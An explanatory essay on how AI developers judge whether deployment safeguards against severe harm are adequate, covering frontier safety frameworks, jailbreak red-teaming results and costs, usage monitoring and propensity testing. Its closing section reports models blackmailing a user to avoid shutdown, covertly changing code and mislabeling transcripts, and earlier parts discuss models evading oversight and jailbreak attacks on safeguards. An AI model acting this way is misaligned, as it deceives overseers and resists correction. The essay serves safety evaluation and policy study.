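# Judging whether AI deployment safeguards have made severe harm unlikely enough

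## The test developers set themselves before release

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on what they will do when a model becomes able to contribute to mass death, or to damage on a similar scale. Under these policies, a company tests new models for a short list of dangerous abilities and adds safeguards if it finds one. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers), monitor accounts, verify users or restrict access. Before release, someone at the company has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, April 17). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

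### A novice and a biological weapon

A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon illustrates most of the vocabulary in these documents. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and where the AI would make a difference. In this example, the person has some basic training but no expert to ask. OpenAI divides the steps into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and its tests cover tasks where a novice is likely to get stuck, such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. Researchers call the extra chance of success that the model gives this person "uplift".

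A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the uplift starts to matter. Google calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the biological one when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and uplift to someone who has, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

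Developers define severe harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google gives no figure. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in the plain meaning of the word, for existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A biological attack that killed 200 people and injured few others would meet that threshold but not the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

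Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose with no safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. As an invented example, suppose that without generative AI, the annual chance of a novice carrying out a mass-casualty biological attack is 10 in 100,000. Selling the model without safeguards would raise it to 60 in 100,000, and selling it with safeguards would raise it to 15. The model's inherent contribution is then 50 in 100,000 and its residual contribution is 5, so the safeguards have removed nine tenths of the risk the model would have added. The developer has to decide whether the remaining 5 in 100,000 is acceptable. Nobody can observe such probabilities directly, because these attacks are extremely rare, so the developer has to argue from indirect evidence. In a safety case, the developer sets out this argument in full, breaking the claim that the system is safe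 enough for a stated use into parts and giving evidence for each.

### Google's rule, word by word

Google reaches its decision in five steps. It first identifies the risks by writing scenarios and thresholds for each kind of harm. It then assesses the inherent risk with "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around those scenarios. In these tests, it tries to give the model the extra software and computing power that real users might add. Because a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical level. If the model is below every threshold, Google stops there and deems the risk acceptable, reasoning that the model should be unable to contribute much to severe harm.

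Our novice's model is over the threshold, so Google moves on to mitigation. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them may be able to remove the safeguards. Deployment mitigations are the refusals, monitoring and access rules described above. Google then assesses the remaining risk, supports that assessment with a safety case, and sends both to an internal governance body, which decides whether to accept the risk.

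Google's deployment decision depends on a one-sentence test that leaves most of its terms open to interpretation. Google will deem its deployment mitigations adequate if "the evidence suggests" that they have brought "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment" down to an acceptable level.

Google does not say how strongly the evidence must suggest a conclusion, so the governance body could require 60 percent confidence or 99. The procedure does place the burden of proof where one would want it, because external release must wait until the body finds the risk acceptable.

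The size of an increase in risk depends on the baseline. In a footnote to its misuse thresholds, Google defines the comparison as "a baseline without generative AI". Its adequacy rule has no such footnote, and elsewhere Google lets its assessors consider whether rival models with weaker safeguards are already public. Suppose a poorly safeguarded rival had already raised the yearly chance in the invented example to 55 in 100,000. Most would-be attackers would be using that rival, so Google's own release might raise the figure only to 56. The same model with the same safeguards would then add 1 instead of 5, so the choice of baseline can strongly affect whether the safeguards are judged adequate, even before anyone tests them.

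The word "likelihood" is also odd, but for a different reason: read literally, the rule considers how probable harm is and ignores how large it would be. A model that made attacks no more frequent but far deadlier would pass. Google is very unlikely to intend this, since its biological threshold refers to expected harm (probability multiplied by size) and its list of factors includes the consequences of misuse. But the rule itself mentions only likelihood, and Google never requires anyone to state that likelihood as a number. It describes combining test results with "expert-driven estimates of other parameters".

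The reference to a proposed deployment ties the finding to a particular release, which seems right because a model might pass for a trial with a few vetted laboratories but fail for a public service. For small private releases, Google may even skip the capability assessment if the governance body finds the residual risk acceptable assuming the model has reached a threshold. The weakness is that a company could make ten releases, each with an increase it finds acceptable, and the sentence would not require it to add up the ten increases.

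Google's standard for "acceptable" is proportionality, meaning that mitigations should match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". How a company might set the acceptable level is a large, separate question.

### How the sentence got its present form

The rule is recent, and version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February 2025, had no similar rule. It required a corporate governance body to find the safety case "adequate" before general release, and it described a safety case as an argument that the company had minimized severe risks "to an appropriate level". It did not tie adequacy to a change in likelihood, and the requirement did not cover limited releases.

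Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) extended the review to external deployments and introduced the likelihood test. The test measured the increase in the likelihood of *severe* harm and did not mention the proposed deployment. Version 3.1 (2026) added the deployment and dropped "severe", probably because it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, and the same sentence now has to cover both significant and severe harm.

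Other edits of 2026 made some parts stricter and others looser. In version 3.0 Google would accept the risk "if, for example" certain conditions held, which left room for other routes to acceptance; version 3.1 has only "if". The example of effective safeguards also became stricter. In version 3.0 it was that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse) had brought the risk substantially below that of the same model unguarded. On the invented figures, a fall from 50 to 25 might qualify. In version 3.1 the tests should imply that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all. Among the looser edits, the whole assessment used to take the form of a safety case, which is now a supplement to a residual risk assessment. Google also dropped "reliably" from its stated belief that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of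 models with unacceptable risk, though that may just be cautious drafting.

### Misuse and misbehavior

Google lists five factors that its assessors could take into account for misuse. In the novice's case they would come out roughly as follows:

- how well the safeguards work, for instance how often the model refuses dangerous biology questions and how well it stands up to jailbreaks;
- how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, together with the chance that the model's abilities improve after the assessment or that someone disables the safeguards;
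- how widely Google plans to release the model;
- what rival public models can do, and how well their makers guard them;
- how often people have in fact attempted this kind of misuse, and how serious it was.

Under the last factor, the safeguards have to be stronger if the record shows many attempts, and may be weaker if it shows few. This is a little uncomfortable for biological weapons, since there may have been few attempts only because novices have not yet had the means.

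Google keeps a separate list for models that can speed up AI research or that might act against their developers' wishes, which the field calls misalignment. Much of it repeats the misuse list, with three changes. First, it omits comparison with rival models. Google does not explain why, but the likely reason is that if its own model sabotages its systems, the harm is no smaller because another company sells a similar model. Second, it adds propensity, meaning how often a model tends to act in a given way when it is able to. Third, the safeguards must hold against "the model in question" as well as against outsiders. The lowest threshold in this area concerns a model's ability to notice its circumstances and evade basic oversight. At that threshold, Google may accept the risk on propensity alone, whatever the state of the safeguards, if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies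 that would make it dangerous.

The two lists also apply to different kinds of deployment. The misuse test covers only external release, because Google judges that background checks and access restrictions address the risk from its own staff. The test for research ability and misalignment also covers "high-risk internal deployment", meaning use by employees for work such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. The 2026 version replaced the 2025 version's "large scale" with "high-risk", so the test now depends on what employees use the model for rather than how many of them use it. The older wording would not have covered a few engineers letting a model rewrite security software.

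### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI will not deploy a model above a High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the proposed deployment, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what efficacy threshold it should meet. The resulting Safeguards Report should cover the routes to harm and the safeguards meant to block each one, how well those safeguards work, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable limits of the information.

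OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads this report alongside a second one on the model's capabilities. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then assesses the residual risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to deploy the model. It can recommend release if it "is confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more testing, or judge the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The leadership makes the final decision. Like Google, the group also considers what other companies have released and how well they safeguard it.

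OpenAI's framework lets the company argue that a malicious user such as the novice cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch him before he does unacceptable harm, or that he will never get access. At least one of these claims must cover every plausible known route. The framework pairs each claim with possible evidence, such as how much effort testers needed to break the safeguards, what share of harmful exchanges a monitor catches, how quickly staff patch a newly found jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open undetected. Another table covers misaligned models, where the available claims include reliable oversight, sound values, and the inability to act alone.

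OpenAI gives all this as illustration and warns against treating it as a definitive checklist. The company used to rerun the dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards on and look for lower scores, but it now calls that approach flawed. A model's refusal to answer a fixed list of test questions is weak evidence of what it will do when a determined person keeps asking in other ways.

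The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) is firmer in places. Published in May, it describes how OpenAI's practices fit emerging law, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation. OpenAI commits to estimating the severity and probability of biological, cyber and loss-of-control harms, and to leaving "appropriate safety margins" when it accepts residual risk. As an example of caution, it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It also commits to writing down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This last commitment is perhaps the most useful in the document, because later readers can check the decision against the written record.

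By autumn 2026, OpenAI had begun to apply the test earlier in a model's development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability brings new complications. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, it described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model advances to each. The emphasis shifts from containing the model during research, to testing its alignment and monitoring its behavior inside the company, to guarding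 against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

The 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a higher threshold, Critical, for abilities that open a new kind of threat with no precedent. It contains no detailed safeguards for that level, but it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On August 18, 2026, before any such update, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, may meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*,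 the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in the meantime. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

### Anthropic weighs risk against benefit

Anthropic once promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, which is close to Google's test. It dropped this promise in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

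Anthropic has replaced its old promise with Risk Reports. Each report describes what the models can do, the threat models, and the mitigations in force, and assesses the overall level of risk. It also gives the company's reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying the models. Google's sentence doesn't mention benefits, although its reference to proportionality allows for them indirectly. Under Anthropic's test, a model with a larger residual risk could pass if it did enough good, and a model of little use could in principle fail even if its risk were small.

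Anthropic's policy still includes a likelihood test, in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. For the threat of novices making weapons, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. A "strong argument" is a higher standard than "evidence suggests", and the same claim covers theft, which Google handles under a separate heading. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It commits to keeping certain protections in place and expects them to continue to meet the recommended standard for this threat, but declines to guarantee that they will do so against attackers who keep adapting.

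### Whether the standard says anything

One could object that "sufficiently minimize" has almost no content as a standard. To minimize a risk is to make it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" weakens this to "small enough". Since the purpose of the test is to decide on release, "small enough" can only mean small enough to release. OpenAI's standard is then circular, because it amounts to releasing the model when OpenAI judges the risk low enough to release it. Google's "acceptable level" has the same problem. No test result could contradict either statement, because neither specifies a value to compare the result with.

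This criticism of the sentences seems correct, but it is less damaging to the frameworks, which add requirements that a company can visibly fail to meet. In the novice example, if the threat model includes a banned user who opens a new account, and the Safeguards Report doesn't cover how easily testers opened new accounts, then the report is defective by OpenAI's own rules, however "sufficiently" is defined. The rule on rivals also imposes some constraints. OpenAI may relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it assesses that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor.

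These requirements do not determine whether the safeguards are sufficient, even when the report is complete and honest. OpenAI picks the efficacy thresholds itself. If testers needed 40 hours to break the safeguards on our model, the framework would require someone to record that figure, but it does not set a standard for judging whether 40 hours is a lot.

Developers can fairly say that nobody yet knows how to do better. Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which mitigations safety will require, and a precise numerical limit would be uninformative if no one could measure against it. Anthropic also acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Such differences matter more if developers come to share a common test. According to InfoCom's *Η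 OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman want every company to prove that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first such limit, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They leave open who would enforce the limits.

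## Evidence that safeguards against misuse work

OpenAI's three possible claims about malicious users are robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. In an appendix on how to support and assess these claims, OpenAI concedes that many of the techniques need further research.

### Robustness and the refusal rate

A model is robust if users cannot get harmful help from it, even with jailbreaks. The model may refuse to help, or its developers may have removed the relevant knowledge. The simplest measure of robustness is the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests on a fixed list that the model declines. A model that declines 99 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen deadlier has a refusal rate of 99 percent.

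A poor score is enough to refute the claim, but a good score gives it much less support, since the novice can keep asking or look for a jailbreak that someone else has found, and he needs only one that works. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, compared 39 models' results on an ordinary safety test with their results under jailbreak attack, and every model did worse under attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

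OpenAI's appendix puts red-teaming first among its tests of robustness. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. OpenAI wants the results expressed as "success per resources", meaning what the attackers achieved for the time, money or skill they used.

### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, attacked four leading models in the same way: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the team compiled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattack). Half are narrow technical questions, each reviewed by two outside experts. The other half state a harmful aim more openly. The team built its attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted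 from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75 percent), because a single reusable method would then work on most of the domain.

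The table shows results from Timm and colleagues. They estimated the costs for an attacker who tries random attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak.

| Model | Requests answered with no attack (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost to find one, chemical | Cost to find one, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
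| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $102 | over $14,200 |

With no attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer to only one of 360 requests, even though the researchers sent each request ten times and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. The two models would therefore score the same on a refusal benchmark, but attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

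In FAR.AI's best-known figures, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok, about $278 on Gemini, and more than $14,200 on the other two models. The first two figures are averages, the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, while the third is a statistical lower bound calculated from having found none, so they aren't directly comparable. The costs in the table all use one method, and in the chemical domain they are still more than 130 times as high for the other two models as for Grok, and more than 40 times as high as for Gemini.

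The biology results matter most for our novice, and the four models don't differ there, since nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of them. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every domain, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's zero for biology. One likely reason for the zero is that companies have concentrated their filters on biology. Google's system blocked 97 percent of the technical biology requests and all of the openly harmful ones before Gemini could answer, but almost nothing in the other domains. Such filters can't fully explain robustness, though, because OpenAI's system blocked very few chemical requests in advance and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the attacks in that domain.

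The count of zero for biology may also be too low. Another AI model graded the answers, and when people checked 600 of its grades, they found it had missed 24 percent of the real successes overall and 33 percent of those in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. The 33 percent comes from only 60 answers, and the miss rate can't be the same for every attack, since the grader did recognize ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But it may still have missed some on Grok 4.5 or Gemini. This is less of a concern for the two strongest models. The checkers read 100 random answers each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look at the disputed cases, found no successful attack in either sample.

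FAR.AI's test also excluded attacks that adapt to a particular model's answers, which can be more powerful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, presented an automated attack of this kind in February 2026 and reported that it generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI tested only chat and included no long tasks in which a model uses tools. Its graders judged whether an answer was specific and on topic, but not whether it was correct. The cost estimates cover the price of queries but not the labor of building FAR.AI's software.

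FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and it seems right to read the results that way. They are strong evidence that Grok and Gemini are not robust in four domains, because the attacks required few resources and other companies already block them. The results also show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common attacks. How much we can conclude from zero successful attacks is a separate statistical question.

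### Hours instead of pass rates

FAR.AI's figures also show why a pass rate is hard to interpret. Only 1.8 percent of the random attacks became universal jailbreaks on Gemini, compared with 46 percent of the expert's attacks. The model and its safeguards were the same, so the difference came from how the attacks were chosen. A developer could raise its pass rate without making its model any safer by adding a thousand weak attacks to the test.

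The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its red team needs to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the team's leader, reports that this took about 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This roughly 40-fold increase matches the improvement between model generations reported in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The team still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

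All of these models would have failed a pass/fail test, which would not have shown the improvement. The hours a jailbreak takes are also easier to compare with the time and skill of the attacker in a threat model. If our novice has a few free weekends and no background in AI security, a jailbreak that takes professionals 40 hours is probably beyond him, but one that takes them 10 minutes may not be.

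The institute's more recent results are mixed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, as summarized by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI later found none on GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, while the institute's testers could change theirs until something worked. OpenAI had also fixed the specific weaknesses by then, although the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

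An effort figure means little unless the tester also describes the test conditions. When the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others separately. If an attack takes six hours under such conditions, an equally skilled outsider without these advantages would usually need longer. If testers with this access found nothing, that would be much better evidence that the safeguards work than if testers limited to the public chat window found nothing.

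The main objection to counting the hours it takes to find a jailbreak is that only the first attacker has to put them in. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and that attackers with little skill got past the new model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is therefore meaningful only alongside the time the company takes to fix it.

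### Bounties and trials by the developers

Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards. In April 2026, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak had to make the model answer all five biology safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity, and testing ran for three months.

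A winning entry in such a program disproves the claim that the tested version is robust, though the company can then repair it and test again. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. It would suggest that three months and $25,000 were not enough for the participants to succeed, but anyone who found a jailbreak could have chosen not to submit it. OpenAI also included only Codex Desktop, so a good result would not automatically apply to the ChatGPT website or the interface for software developers.

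Anthropic has relied heavily on Constitutional Classifiers, which screen exchanges for dangerous content. British and American government testers attacked several versions of these classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic responded by changing the system's design and improving its filters. The UK AI Security Institute reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in total through its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

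These trials are probably better evidence of the companies' direction than of whether a given release is safe. The two companies whose models resisted FAR.AI's attacks had spent more than a year improving layered defenses, and that effort seems to matter more than the model's capability. Davies found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. In its own rankings, F5 Labs (2026) found in July that the average performance of recent flagship models clustered between 38 and 53 percent, while their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will be more robust just because it is more capable.

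OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and its program of internal and external attacks. A comparison with the previous model is useful, but it cannot show that the new one is robust enough. FAR.AI makes the same criticism of developers' reports in general.

### What an attacker gets from a jailbreak

Even a universal jailbreak may not give an attacker all the help he needs. Suppose a novice attacker needs help at ten points in his project, and his jailbreak works on 75 percent of requests. If each request succeeded or failed independently, he would get help with all ten on the first try only about 6 percent of the time. He can ask again, but this gap between one request and a full project is why testers should report how much of the whole harmful task a model still completes after a jailbreak.

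Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model less capable, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues advise against relying on this effect to make the model's help less useful, citing recent work in which it disappears as models improve. The GPT-5.6 results are consistent with that work. Penligent reports that the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks involving tools and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability.

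A narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyberattack tasks. Anthropic has since restored the model. It also published a list of which harms its cyber classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, so outsiders can tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed.

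The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks but advises against using it yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four ratings, each from zero to three: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it was to find. The capability rating limits the final result. It is three if the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, and zero if the attacker could do just as well with existing tools.

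Separating ease of use from ease of discovery is an improvement, because a jailbreak that is hard to discover can be easy to use once published. The capability rating, however, has the same weakness as Google's comparison with rival models. A jailbreak of a well-protected model could score zero because a badly protected rival already provides the same help. That would be a sensible reason to fix other weaknesses first, but it wouldn't show that the safeguards had worked.

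### Usage monitoring

The second claim comes into play when the model does help, and automated monitors and human staff have to stop the user in time.

A monitor usually starts with a classifier, which can miss harmful exchanges or raise false alarms about harmless ones. OpenAI's appendix uses two related measures. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flags that are harmful. In an invented example, users hold a million conversations about biology a day, and 10 of them involve someone planning an attack. The classifier misses 10 percent of harmful conversations and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 harmful conversations, along with about 10,000 from students, doctors and researchers. If the staff can read 1,000 conversations a day, they will probably see only one of the nine.

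A recall of 90 percent therefore isn't enough to support the monitoring claim. The company also needs to report how many false alarms the classifier raises and how many flags its staff can handle. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce the number of flags but miss more attackers. In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic's filters blocked all 360 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model answered. But the researchers sent no harmless requests, so the test didn't measure false alarms, and a filter that blocked everything would have done equally well.

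How much an account ban helps depends on how soon it follows the misuse and how long the attacker needs the model. A hacker who depends on the model for a month-long operation loses most of the help if staff ban him on the second day. Our novice might get all his answers in one afternoon, and a ban three days later can't take them back. He would still have laboratory work to do, though, and OpenAI's plan to build up its channels to law enforcement could help at that stage.

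OpenAI proposes to track whether its monitoring teams meet their response-time targets. Perhaps the most convincing test would be a blind one, in which red-teamers pose as attackers on ordinary accounts without the staff's knowledge. Catching nearly all of them early in the task would support the claim that the safeguards work. The claim would fail if red-teamers regularly finished before being caught, or if they could open new accounts after a ban. OpenAI's appendix already includes a test of whether banned users can return on new accounts.

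Monitoring also affects how to interpret the figures for how much effort a jailbreak takes. OpenAI switched off some enforcement for the institute's biosecurity tests, so bans hindered those testers less than they would a real attacker, who might lose his account before finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its tests, and a working monitor should detect that kind of traffic. But an attacker who copies a finished jailbreak needs far fewer attempts, which leaves much less for a monitor to detect.

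There is little evidence on repair time, the last of the monitoring measures, but some repairs have been quick. When the US government's testing center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an outsider control a session or impersonate the user, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. These were partly conventional software flaws, and jailbreaks may be harder to fix because attackers can often find a variation that still works. DeepSeek, by contrast, released a new model with a known weakness still in place.

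Whether one day is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers find the next weakness. Suppose a skilled team needs six hours to find each new jailbreak and the company needs 24 hours to repair it. If the team starts each search only after the previous jailbreak is repaired, it will have a usable one for 24 out of every 30 hours, or 80 percent of the time. If it keeps searching during repairs, it will always have one after the first six hours. Both results assume that the company learns of each jailbreak immediately. AI Frontiers argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report what they find, and the arithmetic supports this, because the company can't begin a repair until it knows about the jailbreak.

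### Trust-based access

The third claim concerns who gets access to the model. OpenAI can release it first to customers it trusts, verify identities, limit how much people may use it, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for vetted users. It then has to argue that nobody with access will use the model to cause severe harm.

This claim has the least direct evidence. The only assessment of it in OpenAI's appendix is to widen the group of users gradually and monitor carefully for abuse. If one person in a million would misuse the model, a trial with 10,000 people would include no such person 99 percent of the time, even without vetting. A trial without incidents would therefore provide very little evidence about a later release to millions. The result also depends on the monitoring, because undetected abuse looks the same as no abuse.

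Testers could probe the access rules by applying under false identities and counting how many applications succeed, or by checking whether an approved laboratory knows which of its employees are using the model. The claim that the rules work would gain support if nearly all the false applicants failed, but a case of a banned user returning under another name would refute it. Even if the company vets a laboratory correctly, someone could steal a password from the laboratory and gain access to a dangerous model.

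OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its behavior can be adjusted for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This could let OpenAI be strict with suspicious accounts without obstructing everyone else, but it also makes red-teaming results depend on the account used. A tester with a flagged account may meet stronger defenses than a novice with a new account would, so OpenAI should state which kind of account produced each result.

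Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or fix the model they are using, because they can run it on their own computers. The case that safeguards prevent misuse must then depend entirely on the model's robustness, and Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

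## Evidence about what the model itself tends to do

Refusals, monitoring and access rules are mostly meant to stop users with bad intentions. But a model can also cause harm while working for a well-meaning user, especially as an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Suppose engineers ask such an agent to maintain the software that controls access to their company's systems. To measure its capability, testers order it to switch off a security monitor unnoticed, and it succeeds in 80 of 100 trials. To measure its propensity, they give it ordinary maintenance work with the same opportunity, and it leaves the monitor alone in all 1,000 trials.

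### Propensity in Google's test

Propensity matters more at some of Google's thresholds than at others. For a model that can greatly accelerate or automate AI research, the other safeguards can be weaker if the model has a record of good behavior, but Google still has to assess them. A low propensity can be enough by itself only at the lower, tracked level, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Our maintenance agent might pass at that level because of its 1,000 clean trials, even though it can switch off the monitor four times out of five.

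Relying on an agent's test results would be reasonable under some conditions. The agent has to meet roughly the same situations at work as in the tests, and behave the same way in both. The company can't have retrained it since the tests, or given it new instructions that change its behavior. The failure rate also has to be low enough for the amount of use, since one failure in 100,000 tasks could mean several a day in a popular product.

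However, Google defines this level by abilities that undermine the conditions. A model that can notice its circumstances and evade basic oversight is better able than its predecessors to tell a test from real work and to misbehave without leaving evidence. The finding that would excuse the model from stronger safeguards is therefore hardest to establish at the level where Google accepts it.

Google has a partial answer. The level begins where Google "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control, and a model might reach that point while still being clumsy. The level also covers significant rather than severe harm, and Google repeats the assessment periodically. If a model has only just reached the level, and a slightly weaker version with nearly the same training behaved well, it seems fair to infer that the new model will too. That inference weakens with each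 later generation. If Google relies on propensity alone and is wrong, it may have no monitoring that would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to keep some even for a model that passes.

### Staged opportunities to misbehave

The most direct way to measure propensity is to give a model a job and tools in a simulated workplace where it has the option to cause harm. In high-stakes simulations of this kind, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found frontier models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coaching whistleblowers. In scenarios from the previous year, models had blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

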